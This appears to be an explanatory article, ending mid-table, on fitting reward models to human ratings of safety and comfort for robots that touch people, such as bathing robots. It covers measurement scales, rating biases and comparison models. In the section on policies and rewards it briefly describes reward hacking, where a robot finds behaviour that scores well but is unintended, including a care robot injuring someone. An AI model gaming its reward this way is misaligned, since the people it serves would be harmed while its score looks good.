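# Learning reward models from human ratings of robot safety and comfort during physical interaction

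## Robots that touch people, and rewards learned from judgements

In physical human-robot interaction, a robot touches a person or moves so close that contact is possible. This includes machines that wash, dress and feed people who cannot do these things alone, exoskeletons that push on a walking person's leg, and robot arms that share a workbench with a factory worker. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) separates direct interaction, such as a handshake or help during surgery, from proximity interaction, in which robot and person work side by side and need not touch. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) argue in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that because people move unpredictably, even a robot that plans its paths to avoid contact might still touch someone.

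A robot that touches people has to avoid hurting them and behave in a way they will put up with. Engineers can write injury limits as numbers, such as a maximum force in newtons or a maximum speed in metres per second. Comfort is hard to specify this way, so many researchers ask people to judge what the robot did, fit a model to the judgements, and have the robot optimise what the model predicts. In machine learning this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is best known as a way of training chatbots, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to work from 2011 on learning from comparisons between behaviours.

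### Who starts the contact

*An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) sorts touch by who initiates it. A person initiates touch when stroking a robot pet, and a nursing robot does when it reaches out and wipes someone's arm. In a handshake both move, and the initiator is ambiguous. Accidental collisions fall outside this scheme because nobody intends them, but anyone who lets robots work without cages still has to plan for them.

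When a person pushes a robot's arm away, the push is already a judgement of what the arm was doing, and the robot can learn from it. But when the robot does the touching, it tries out every new force on somebody's body. In *PrioriTouch*, a study of robot arms that touch a person in several places at once, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) call such direct trial and error impractical and potentially unsafe, and they move the risky part into a simulation. Judgements are of little use as a safeguard against collisions, because a person can only give one after being hit.

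### A robot that gives a bed bath

A robot arm that washes a person in bed is a good running example. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes a research prototype that washes, rinses and dries the forearm of someone lying on a hospital bed. Software uses images from an ordinary camera and a thermal camera to distinguish dry, soapy and wet skin. A planner then plots strokes over the area that needs treatment, and a controller presses a sponge against the arm with a chosen force. Four springs behind the sponge let it tilt and give as it passes over the limb.

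Suppose a programmer wants this robot to be gentle, and writes:

$$\text{score} = \text{skin cleaned} - \lambda \times \text{force}$$

The weight λ sets how much cleaning the robot should give up to press one newton less, and a good value is hard to choose. With a large λ, the best-scoring robot holds the sponge just above the skin and washes nothing. With a small λ, it scrubs hard. Zanella and colleagues point out a similar gap in safety standards, which a robot can satisfy by staying switched off. The right force also changes within a single bath. Caregivers recommend long, firm strokes for washing, partly because these help the circulation, but they pat the skin dry because people who spend long periods in a bed or wheelchair can have skin that blisters and tears. The RABBIT controller is therefore stiffer when it washes and softer when it dries.

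Comfort with touch also depends on the body part. For the PrioriTouch study, Madan and colleagues surveyed 98 people aged 32 to 77, many of them with disabilities or limited mobility, about robot contact on 37 regions of the body. For practical help, respondents were most open to touch on the arms, hands and back, and they rarely selected the buttocks or genitals. So λ would have to become at least 37 numbers for each person. Even those would be provisional, because what people say they will accept can differ from how the contact feels, and comfort changes with posture, clothing and fatigue.

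In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded three trained clinicians, who wore gloves with 65 pressure pads each, as they washed six volunteers. The clinicians demonstrated "mild" and "strong" pressure and decided for themselves what the words meant. They used only mild pressure on the face, and strong pressure in just one of eight neck recordings. The mild recordings were nearly useless as data because in several cases the pressure fell below the 0.04 newtons that the gloves could detect, and most of the signal was indistinguishable from noise. A designer who wants to copy professionals' gentleness into a formula would need to measure the light pressures that these gloves missed.

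Force alone doesn't determine how people judge a robot's touch. Chen and colleagues had a robot draw a towel-covered hand along the forearms of 56 people, with an average force of 2.44 newtons, roughly the weight of a 250-gram object. The motion was the same for everyone, but the robot told half the participants that it was cleaning their arm and the other half that it was comforting them. More people in the comforting condition agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them. No function of force, speed and position alone can reproduce that difference, because those quantities were the same in both conditions. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, a spoken warning before the touch made responses less favourable, perhaps because the voice startled people. Every participant still let the robot touch them a second time.

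### Policy, trajectory, reward

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. The robot's state $s$ at each moment includes the angles of its joints, the position of the forearm and the force on the sponge. An action $a$ might be a small movement downwards. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action. Running the policy for a while produces a trajectory $\tau$, which for a robot that touches people is a sequence of positions, speeds and contacts. A trajectory can be as short as one stroke down the forearm or as long as the whole bath.

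*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats the probability of a trajectory as a product that gains two factors with every step. Written out, it begins

$$\Pr(\tau) = \Pr(s_0) \times \pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \times \Pr(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \times \cdots$$

The probability of a stroke is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the policy picks a certain action and the probability that this action leads to a certain new state. The robot's designers control only the $\pi$ factors, which are the policy's action probabilities. The next state also depends on things the robot doesn't choose, including the person being bathed. Lakshmipathy and colleagues saw their volunteers move a great deal, sometimes on their own and sometimes in response to the washing. The same policy can therefore produce a pleasant stroke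 on one arm and a clumsy one on another.

A reward is a number that measures how good an action was in its state, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Traditionally, a designer writes the reward function by hand, as with the λ formula above. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how this tends to lead to reward hacking, where the system finds behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer intended. The hovering sponge would be a harmless example. They give the more serious example of a care robot that injures somebody.

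A reward model replaces the handwritten formula with a function fitted to human judgements. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes this function as $\hat{r}$. The hat marks it as an estimate, because we cannot observe a person's true reward function, only what the person says or does about particular trajectories. A reward model that predicts comfort from features of motion or contact is a comfort model. People usually judge whole trajectories because they cannot rate every millimetre of a stroke.

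### Once round the loop

In the bathing example, a round of learning starts with the robot washing a forearm with several strokes that differ in force and speed. The person might rate each stroke from one to five, pick the better of two, or just complain. The PrioriTouch system of Madan and colleagues uses complaints, turning "my stomach hurts a bit" into a request for a small decrease in force on the abdomen. An algorithm then fits a reward model that gives high scores to the strokes the person liked. For comparisons, it commonly uses the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Next, the robot searches for a policy that scores well under the reward model, often in simulation so that the person doesn't have to undergo thousands of trial strokes. Then it washes the arm again, and the person judges the new strokes.

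RABBIT used participants' judgements of comfort to set the robot's force, but did not learn a reward model from them. Before the bath, the experimenters started from a preset force and changed it if the participant found it uncomfortable. They made no further adjustments, and Madan and colleagues note that a single calibration may fall short when someone's preferences change halfway through.

There are two reasons to keep collecting judgements. First, a policy that maximises a learned score tends to arrive at strokes unlike any the person has judged, and for those strokes the score is an extrapolation. Second, the person will have changed, and someone who tensed up at the first stroke may be half asleep by the tenth. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that people adjust to the robot while it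 adjusts to their feedback, so the model's target shifts during fitting.

Who decides when to give a judgement also matters. Coroiu and colleagues put 44 people in a virtual workshop, where they sorted crates that a humanoid robot brought and took away, and asked them for a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance. One group answered whenever a prompt appeared, while the other opened the question themselves when they had something to report. The prompted group gave more answers, about nine per person against five, and 93 per cent of them were positive, against 78 per cent of the volunteered ones. The volunteered answers, though fewer, matched a later questionnaire on perceived safety much better. The prompts appeared just as a task finished, which may have made people more generous. The robot never adapted to anyone's answers, so the experiment tested only the judging step.

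### Feeling safe and being safe

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels with a robot. Comfort is how acceptable the person finds its motion or touch, physically and mentally. Physical safety is how unlikely the robot is to cause pain or injury, which engineers judge from force, pressure, energy, speed and distance. Researchers often treat perceived safety and comfort as the same thing. In *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021) reviewed 114 papers and found that "comfort" was the most common term. They counted discomfort only when it came from a sense of possible harm. A broader definition of comfort is more useful for a robot that bathes people, since someone can feel safe and still dislike cold water under the elbow.

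Physical safety is also hard to define precisely. Zanella and colleagues ask whether it means freedom only from injury or also from pain and discomfort, and whether a robot with a small chance of doing harm counts as safe. Rubagotti and colleagues quote one definition that allows mild bruises in the worst case.

How comfortable a robot's touch feels sometimes matches how safe it is. In a study by Chen and colleagues, a robot wiped people's forearms. Its controller aimed to hold the force between 1 and 3 newtons and would have stopped the robot if the force reached 30. No participant reported pain, and most called the force comfortable.

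A safe robot can still frighten people. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) compares ten people's reactions to large automated vehicles in reality and in virtual reality. Three of them felt less safe in virtual reality, although they knew that nothing there could hit them.

People may not notice harm when they rate a robot. Soap or water that a bathing robot misses can irritate the skin and encourage inflammation and the growth of microbes. These effects appear later, but the RABBIT participants rated each treatment as soon as it was over. One participant, who had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years, did notice soap and water left under the arm and named it as the main discomfort of the session. A person with less feeling in that arm might have noticed nothing and given the same bath the highest rating.

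Some harmful contact hurts at once, and a person would presumably complain about it immediately. Lakshmipathy and colleagues replayed a clinician's back-washing motion on a robot arm without force feedback, and the arm pressed so much harder than the clinician had that the mannequin shook. The arm did better with feedback, except when friction curled the robot's fingers. It could then push further and further into the body, because the bent fingers could not produce the target pressure reading. The researchers added a time limit to stop this and judge the system unready for people.

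These situations affect a robot that learns from judgements in very different ways. Pain that people report trains the model correctly. Groundless fear makes the robot slower or more distant than it needs to be. This reduces performance, but may be worth accepting, since Rubagotti and colleagues warn that prolonged stress around robots can itself damage health. Unnoticed harm is the most serious problem. If quick, light rinsing feels pleasant but leaves soap behind, people will rate it highly, the model will score it highly, and optimisation will produce more of it.

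Any learned comfort model raises two questions. The first is how well it can learn what people judge to be safe and comfortable, given how much they differ and how few judgements they will give. The second is how a high score relates to harm, since a model can predict ratings almost perfectly and still miss a hazard that the raters missed. The evidence on both is thinner than the volume of research suggests. Of the 20 studies of robots trained with human feedback that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, only one measured perceived safety. In their own experiment, they also computed how close the robot came to a collision. On that measure, volunteered answers had only a weak advantage, and the result was consistent with no advantage.

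## What a rating of safety or comfort measures

A comfort model learns from people's answers, so its quality depends on what they were asked. Researchers ask people whether they felt safe, comfortable or in control, whether they trusted the robot, and whether they could tell what it would do next. The answers tend to rise and fall together, but this doesn't make them interchangeable. In *Human Factors Considerations for Quantifiable Human States in Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Abdulazeem and Hu (2023) reviewed 15 years of studies of robot arms in physical contact with people. They criticize researchers for using words like "stress", "strain" and "frustration" without defining them, and suspect that trust appears so popular as a topic partly because it has few synonyms.

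### Where the words come apart

Trust is the expectation that the robot will do what it should. Rubagotti and colleagues counted it in their survey only when it meant trust that the robot would do no harm, but people also use the word for competence. Someone could trust a bathing robot never to hurt them and still not trust it to rinse off the soap. Sense of control is the feeling that one can influence what happens, for instance by making the robot stop. Predictability is how well a person can tell what the robot will do next. Predictability often helps. Rubagotti and colleagues describe an experiment in which advance notice of an industrial arm's movements reduced people's mental strain. But in the nursing study by Chen and colleagues, people welcomed the touch less when a spoken warning made it more predictable.

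Even comfort may not be a single quantity. *A Review on Human Comfort Factors, Measurements, and Improvements in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Yan and Jia, 2022) explains that some researchers place comfort and discomfort on one scale, from extreme discomfort through neutral to extreme comfort, while others think the two have different causes. On a single scale, a bathing robot can make up for a pinch with warm water, but if comfort and discomfort are separate, the person can feel both at once, and a model with one output cannot represent that.

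*Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021) is the most direct attempt to separate these constructs. In the study, 27 young adults, most of whom had never seen a real robot, played a quiz with Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid robot. Pepper asked the questions aloud while an experimenter controlled its speech from behind one-way glass. After every four questions, Pepper changed its behaviour, and the participant filled in questionnaires on the tablet in the robot's chest.

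Everyone went through five conditions, which is the "five" in the two-by-five design. The "two" is the order. For 14 people the unpredictable and faulty behaviour came at the end, and for the other 13 it came straight after the baseline. Average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers always better:

| Condition | What the robot did | Comfort (1–7) | Perceived safety (1–5) | Control (1–8) | Trust (%) |
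|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Asked easy questions and gave neutral feedback | 5.02 | 3.70 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Discomfort | Belittled the person after every answer | 3.99 | 3.34 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
| Unpredictability | Announced an error, slept for 30 seconds, then approached with an alarm sound | 4.55 | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Loss of control | Came within about 0.6 metres and kept demanding answers to sums | 3.56 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
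| Distrust | Stopped responding and marked right answers wrong | 3.41 | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

The demanding robot reduced people's sense of control the most and the faulty one reduced trust the most, yet their ratings for perceived safety were almost the same, at 2.97 and 2.90. The safety rating alone would not be enough to determine whether a robot should back away or fix its speech recognition. The insults reliably lowered comfort, but the drop in perceived safety was not statistically reliable. The researchers designed the unpredictable behaviour specifically to make people feel unsafe, but it reliably reduced only trust. Akalin and colleagues suggest that people forgave it because it was brief and didn't spoil the game.

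The order of the faults made no reliable difference to any of the four ratings, though with 13 or 14 people per group only a large difference would have shown up. A bigger weakness is that the baseline always came first, so boredom or fatigue could explain some of the fall from baseline.

Akalin and colleagues then calculated how the ratings correlated within each person. Perceived safety correlated at 0.78 with comfort, 0.72 with sense of control and 0.67 with trust, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These numbers are probably too high, because the eight items in the perceived-safety questionnaire included "uncomfortable–comfortable", "lack in control–in control" and "unreliable–reliable", which overlap with the other ratings. The robot also never touched anyone, so the figures may not carry over to a robot that washes or lifts people.

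### What the questionnaires ask

The Godspeed questionnaires, published in 2009, are a common way to measure impressions of robots. In the perceived-safety part, people rate their emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. Neither the instructions nor the scales mention danger, injury or the robot.

The third item also runs backwards, because the high end is the bad end. Its effect shows up in Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether the items in a scale belong together:

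$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the summed score. When items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and α approaches 1. An item scored in the opposite direction offsets the others, and α can drop below zero. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the three items had an α of −0.27 before the researchers reverse-scored the surprise item and 0.72 afterwards. They still left the scale out of their analysis because they judged its items a poor fit to perceived safety.

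Averaging the three answers without reversing the last one could seriously distort a reward model. A person who is relaxed, calm and not at all surprised would score (5 + 5 + 1) / 3, or about 3.7, while a person who is relaxed, calm and very surprised would score 5, the maximum. A robot that maximised this average would try to surprise people while keeping them relaxed and calm.

The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an expert-reviewed checklist, gives the development of the whole Godspeed series a score of only 23 per cent. The developers receive credit for defining their constructs and measuring reliability, but none for testing validity or checking statistically whether the items group together as intended.

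In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) define perceived danger as the anticipation of harmful consequences from a real or imagined interaction. They consider it more than the opposite of perceived safety, since people rarely think about feeling safe until they stop feeling it. They wrote 22 questions and recruited 340 people, who each watched one of four videos and then answered the questions online on a six-point scale. One video showed a large robotic arm flipping a person upside down and throwing them out of a chair, and another showed a robot touching a girl's cheeks.

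Factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer alike, turned up four groups. Molan and colleagues kept the three strongest questions from each:

- affective states: how nervous, anxious and stressed the person would feel;
- physical vulnerability: how exposed to injury they would be, how severe it might be, and how likely the robot was to cause pain;
- ominousness: how menacing, threatening and intimidating the robot was;
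- cognitive readiness: how alert, vigilant and cautious they would be.

The four groups of answers correlated strongly with one another. When 159 new people rated four new videos, including one of a feeding robot, the best-fitting model had one general danger factor behind all 12 answers and a smaller factor for each group. Researchers can therefore average all 12 answers into one score or use a group by itself.

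In a third experiment, people rated three videos on both scales and then ranked the videos, 104 people by danger and 124 by safety. The new scale predicted both sets of rankings better than Godspeed did, though some of that advantage may come from averaging 12 answers instead of three. Finally, 21 people stood in a room while a four-legged robot carried a screwdriver towards them at 0.5 or 2 metres per second. Average perceived danger was 2.09 at the slower speed and 2.37 at the faster one. The gap is small, but Molan and colleagues had told everyone about the robot's fail-safes, and the robot always stopped at least a metre away. The new scale has therefore had much better testing than Godspeed, but mostly on people who imagined being in a video and never on people whom a robot was touching.

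### Quick answers and bodily signals

Asking people 12 questions after every stroke of a sponge is impractical, so the alternative is to ask one question often. In *Evaluation of Human Perceived Safety during HRC Task*, Sahin and Savur had 20 students assemble parts with a robot arm and touch a bar on a tablet after each part to show how safe they felt, from 0 to 1. The students also rated their safety at the end of each trial. The average rating during a trial correlated at 0.69 with the rating at the end, so the two shared a little under half of their variance.

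The timing of the question also affected which robot behaviours people rated lower. Sahin and Savur varied the arm's speed, the jerkiness of its path, and how light a push would make it move on. Starting from normal settings, each of the three changes reliably lowered the ratings given afterwards, but only the lighter push threshold lowered the ratings given during the trial. When the path was already jerky, only the ratings given during the trial showed effects of speed and push threshold. With 20 people and this many tests, some of these differences are probably noise. Still, two engineers could run the same trials, ask at different moments, and end up with models that differ on whether speed matters.

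Hand-held devices record answers continuously. Rubagotti and colleagues describe a modified joystick for reporting emotional state and a hand-held device for reporting comfort. Yan and Jia list problems with a pressure-sensitive button: people press it by accident, press with varying force for the same discomfort over a long session, and forget about it when they are absorbed in a task. Forgetting is the worst of these problems for a fitted model, because the missing presses would be treated as comfort.

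Bodily signals can be measured without asking the person anything. Skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats, and heart rate and pupil size change with stress. People also can't easily fake these signals out of politeness. But the signals mostly measure arousal, meaning how strongly someone is reacting, and are a much weaker guide to whether the reaction is pleasant. Yan and Jia note that pupils widen with pleasure as well as fear. One common measure of heart rhythm rises with mental stress but also when a person is too hot or too cold, which would be a problem during a bath. Rubagotti and colleagues describe experiments in which Kulić and Croft could detect people's arousal near a moving robot arm but at first could not tell good feelings from bad, because the frowning muscle they relied on barely responded to robot motion. They did better once they fitted a separate model to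 each person.

Akalin and colleagues tried to predict participants' ratings from a wristband that recorded sweat and heartbeat, and from video of the face. They labelled each condition "high" or "low" according to whether the participant had rated its perceived safety above or below their own average. From ten-second segments of data, two algorithms predicted the label correctly 79 and 70 per cent of the time using the wristband, and 57 and 56 per cent of the time using facial expressions, which is not much better than chance. However, the camera stood in a corner and did not film faces straight on.

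There are reasons to doubt the 79 per cent. The researchers dropped 11 of the 27 people because of poor signals. They tested the algorithms on a quarter of the data but do not report keeping the people in the test set out of the training set. Each piece of wristband data also summarised about a minute of signal, so neighbouring pieces overlapped. An algorithm could therefore do well by recognising a particular person at a particular point in the session, which would not help with a new patient. Average heart rate also peaked in the baseline condition and then fell as the session went on. People rated themselves safest in the baseline condition, so a robot that treated a fast pulse as a sign of fear would have misjudged them.

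Such a predictor learns from ratings, so it will reproduce any bias in them, even when no one fills in a rating form.

### Speed and distance

Many studies of perceived safety measure how it depends on things that a robot can control directly. In *Effect of Collaborative Robotic Arm Motion Speed and Human-Robot Distance*, Lei, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested all nine combinations of three robot arm speeds and three distances, and asked people to score how safe they felt. People felt safer when the arm was farther away and when it moved more slowly. Speed mattered most at the middle distance, while distance dominated when the arm was near or far. Perceived safety was affected most when the arm approached the head and least when it approached the hands.

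A model that just adds up a penalty for speed and a bonus for distance would miss this pattern, because it gives speed the same weight everywhere. It needs at least a term that lets the effect of speed change with distance:

$$\hat{r} = w_1 d - w_2 v - w_3(d)\,v$$

Here $d$ is distance, $v$ is speed, and $w_3(d)$ is largest at middle distances. Separate weights for the head and hands would help too.

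These results are hard to apply to a robot whose job is to touch someone. Rubagotti and colleagues cite an earlier study that recommended keeping industrial arms two metres away from people and below 0.5 metres per second to avoid mental strain. A robot that washes a person's forearm cannot keep that distance. A model trained on ratings of nearby motion will reward moving away from the person, and once the sponge is on the skin, the distance is zero and gives the model no useful information.

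### How ratings go wrong

People use scales differently. A simple way to write this down is

$$y_{ij} = a_i + b_i u_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the rating that person $i$ gives stroke $j$, and $u_{ij}$ is how the stroke felt. The term $a_i$ is how generous the person is, $b_i$ is how widely they spread their answers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. If a generous rater happens to receive mostly firm strokes, a model that ignores $a_i$ will conclude that people like firmness. If one person uses the whole scale and another stays between 3 and 4, a model that ignores $b_i$ will mostly fit the first.

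Part of $a_i$ is a settled attitude. In each of their online experiments, Molan and colleagues found that people who already disliked robots, agreeing with statements such as "I don't want a robot to touch me", gave higher danger ratings, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55. In the quiz experiment, people who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, reported feeling less safe, with a correlation of −0.56. It isn't clear whether such people feel more danger or only report more.

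The usual fix is to subtract each person's average rating, much as Akalin and colleagues did with their "high" and "low" labels. This removes $a_i$, but it also removes information about how safe the person felt overall. A patient who is frightened throughout, and never gives a rating above 2 out of 5, will still supply examples of "high" safety.

Memory can also distort a rating given after the bath. Suppose a model treats the rating of a whole bath as the average of the ratings for its strokes. Nine strokes felt like a 5, and one that caught the elbow felt like a 1, so the average is 4.6. If the patient remembers mainly the elbow and rates the bath 2, the model can't tell which stroke lowered the score, so it will underrate the good strokes as well. If the last moment counts most, the robot can raise its score by finishing with a warm towel, without correcting the bad stroke. Sahin and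 Savur found that ratings during and after an experience differ, but they didn't test which moments people weigh most heavily. Asking after each stroke would avoid much of the problem but interrupt the bath.

Politeness can also distort ratings. Some of the participants in the quiz experiment got angry with Pepper, yet most said afterwards that they had enjoyed themselves and would recommend the experiment to friends. They may well have meant it, but they were talking to the person who had built the session. If politeness added half a point to every rating, the model would still rank the strokes in the same order. More likely, politeness raises ratings most for the worst strokes, where a frank rating would be harshest, and the model then underestimates how bad those strokes are. How people are asked can have a similar effect, as with the prompted thumbs-up answers in the virtual workshop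 of Coroiu and colleagues.

The experimenter's presence can also change how safe or comfortable a participant actually feels. Several participants in Akalin and colleagues' study said they were comfortable because someone could step in if anything went wrong. A model fitted to their ratings would overestimate how comfortable a patient would be alone at home with the same robot.

Finally, ratings can change as people get used to robots. Rubagotti and colleagues found that people tended to feel safer around industrial arms if they had previous experience with the task, and Sahin and Savur gave everyone a practice trial to reduce the effect of growing familiarity on their results. But in the quiz experiment, people gave higher trust ratings early on, whichever order of conditions they were given, and the researchers suggest that newcomers start out inclined to trust a machine.

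Habituation is a particular concern when a robot learns how hard to press. Starting with light strokes and gradually pressing harder is considerate, but it makes force and familiarity increase together. The reward model may then learn to predict more comfort from greater force, when the comfort came from getting used to the robot. Mixing the order of light and firm strokes, within a range of force already known to be harmless, would separate the two effects.

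### A painful but necessary stretch

Suppose a robot helps a patient recover movement in a stiff shoulder. It raises the arm to an angle that hurts, holds it there and lowers it. The patient, who has done this stretch with a human therapist for weeks, rates it "safe" and "uncomfortable". It is unclear which of these ratings the robot should maximise.

The instruments can give conflicting results about how safe this patient feels. If she gives the best answer to seven of the eight items on Akalin and colleagues' safety questionnaire and the worst to "uncomfortable–comfortable", she averages 4.5 out of 5. If she answers "extremely" on the Perceived Danger scale for the likelihood of pain and for being alert, vigilant and cautious, and "not at all" for everything else, she averages about 2.7 out of 6. That is higher than the average for the four-legged robot walking towards people at 2 metres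 per second. The scale counts expected pain as a sign of danger, which is reasonable for a stranger's robot in a corridor but wrong for this patient.

If the robot maximises comfort, it will stop stretching the shoulder. Maximising perceived safety doesn't help much, since a robot that leaves the arm alone can also feel perfectly safe. Neither rating includes the reason for the exercise. That has to come from somewhere else, most sensibly from the therapist and the patient agreeing on an angle to reach. The robot can then look for the most comfortable way of getting there:

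$$\max_{\tau}\ \hat{c}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{angle}(\tau) \ge g \ \text{ and } \ \text{force}(\tau) \le F$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the comfort model's score for a trajectory $\tau$, $g$ is the agreed angle, and $F$ is a force limit that doesn't depend on anybody's ratings. The comfort score still affects many choices, such as how quickly the arm rises, how long the robot pauses and whether it gives a warning first. A robot that reduced its force after every complaint, as the PrioriTouch system does, might never reach the angle.

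If $g$ were fixed, the robot would put the therapist's target ahead of the patient's pain. The patient therefore has to be able to stop the robot at any time, and if no trajectory satisfies both conditions, the robot should give up on the angle and keep to the force limit.

The wording of the question also matters here. If comfort means how acceptable someone finds a touch, "uncomfortable" may be the wrong rating to record for a patient who finds the stretch unpleasant but accepts it. Asking both "did that hurt?" and "would you do that again?" would separate unpleasantness from acceptance. Little research shows how well patients can answer such questions about a robot. Abdulazeem and Hu found few studies of physical assistance, and they excluded rehabilitation from their review.

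The patient can't see her own tendons, so her "safe" rating records only what she believes, but it is still worth collecting as a warning sign. If she has rated the stretch safe for weeks and one morning does not, the robot should stop and the therapist should examine her shoulder.

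## How ratings, comparisons and corrections become a reward function

To fit a reward model, an engineer first chooses features, which are numbers that describe a motion, such as its peak force or its speed. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{r}(\tau) = w_1\phi_1(\tau) + w_2\phi_2(\tau) + \cdots + w_n\phi_n(\tau)$$

Each $\phi$ is a feature of the trajectory $\tau$, and each $w$ is an unknown weight. The engineer then writes a formula for how likely a person with given weights is to give a particular response, which can be a rating, a choice between two motions, or a push on the robot's arm. A computer searches for the weights that make the person's actual responses most likely.

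### Ratings as a regression problem

Learning a reward function from ratings is ordinary regression. Yan, Su and Jia (2023), in *Modeling and Analysis of Human Comfort in Human–Robot Collaboration*, fitted comfort models for people who sat at a workbench while a robot handed them parts. The researchers varied how far from the body the robot stopped, how fast it moved, how high it held the part, the path it took and the angle of its gripper. Ten engineering graduate students each rated 60 deliveries from 1 to 5, after practising with some of the most extreme settings so that they knew what the ends of the scale meant.

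The model gives every setting its own comfort value and adds the values up:

$$R = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \alpha_j r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the comfort value of the setting chosen for factor $j$, such as a speed of 0.3 metres per second, and $\alpha_j$ is that factor's weight. Each person gets a separate model, which makes sense because some people like a robot to work close to them and others want it farther away, as Yan and Jia note in their review.

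Separate values for each setting let the model represent a preference that peaks in the middle, which a single weight on speed could not do. The average comfort value was −0.127 at 0.1 metres per second, 0.547 at 0.3 and 0.446 at 0.5. People disliked the slowest speed most because it made them impatient, whereas in the experiment by Lei and colleagues people felt safer the slower the arm moved. Tuning a robot for comfort could therefore lead to a different speed than tuning it for perceived safety.

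After training on 45 of a person's ratings, the model predicted the other 15 with an average accuracy of 81.33 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the same rating could score about as well. With 15 test ratings, the share of exact matches would have to be a multiple of 6.67 per cent. Reported figures such as 88.94 per cent are not, so "accuracy" must be some measure of how close the predictions were. If it means one minus the average error as a share of the scale's four-point range, a model that always answers 3 would score 83 per cent for someone whose ratings are evenly split between 2, 3 and 4. Yan and colleagues say that most of their participants rarely used 1 or 5, but they don't compare their model with a constant guess.

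Yan, Su and Jia report in a two-page companion paper that they have since used the comfort model to supply rewards to a robot planner. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) built similar predictors for pedestrians who encounter a robot, using the minimum distance and the shortest projected time to a collision. Most of their measures of the encounter correlated moderately with reported comfort.

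### Ordinal ratings and personal offsets

Linear regression treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. A patient may not use the scale that way, and may go from 4 to 5 easily but give a 1 only for real pain. An ordinal model drops the assumption. It supposes that the person has a continuous feeling about the motion and reports whichever of five bins the feeling falls into:

$$P(y \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_k - a_i - \hat{r})}}$$

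The thresholds $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ separate the bins, and the computer fits them along with the weights. The offset $a_i$ measures how generously person $i$ rates. With thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a stroke that scores 1 gets a 5 from an average rater about 27 per cent of the time. A rater with an offset of 1 gives the same stroke a 5 half the time, but the stroke's score is still 1 because the offset accounts for the difference.

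A new patient's offset is unknown, so the estimate usually starts at the average offset of earlier patients and moves towards the individual's as ratings come in. With three ratings the estimate stays near the average, and with thirty it mostly reflects the patient.

*Does it Feel Safer?* (Renz, Dargahi Nobari and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly a model can perform on a new person. Twenty male students each assembled seven wooden toys while a robot arm worked at another table, laid parts in front of them or put parts in their hands. After each toy, they filled in a workload questionnaire, which the researchers used as a measure of stress. To compare the scenarios, the researchers converted each score $y$ into a z-score, $z = (y - \bar{y}_i)/s_i$, where $\bar{y}_i$ and $s_i$ are that person's mean and standard deviation. Sharing a workspace with the robot reliably raised stress, but whether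 the robot handed over the parts or put them down made no reliable difference.

For prediction, Renz and colleagues returned to z-scores computed over everybody, because these had done better in a preliminary test. They sorted the scores into low, medium and high stress and trained six kinds of classifier on data from a wristband and a motion-capture system. In ordinary cross-validation, which holds out a random tenth of the data, the best classifier was right 99.9 per cent of the time. When they held out all of one person's data instead, the classifiers were right 45 to 57 per cent of the time.

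The likely cause is the same leak between training and test data that may have inflated Akalin and colleagues' wristband results. The best classifier used 100-second stretches that started only five seconds apart, and all stretches from one toy carried the same label. The result for new people may be no better than always guessing "low", since roughly half of all scores fall below an average.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

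Comparisons avoid some of these problems, because a generous rater and a strict one can both say which of two strokes they liked better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers motion A to motion B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(A)}}{e^{\hat{r}(A)} + e^{\hat{r}(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{r}(A) - \hat{r}(B))}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. As A's score rises further above the other, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, which allows for people being inconsistent.

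Suppose a bathing robot has the reward

$$\hat{r} = -0.2 \times \text{peak force (N)} - 4 \times \text{approach speed (m/s)}$$

and makes two strokes:

| Stroke | Peak force | Approach speed | Score |
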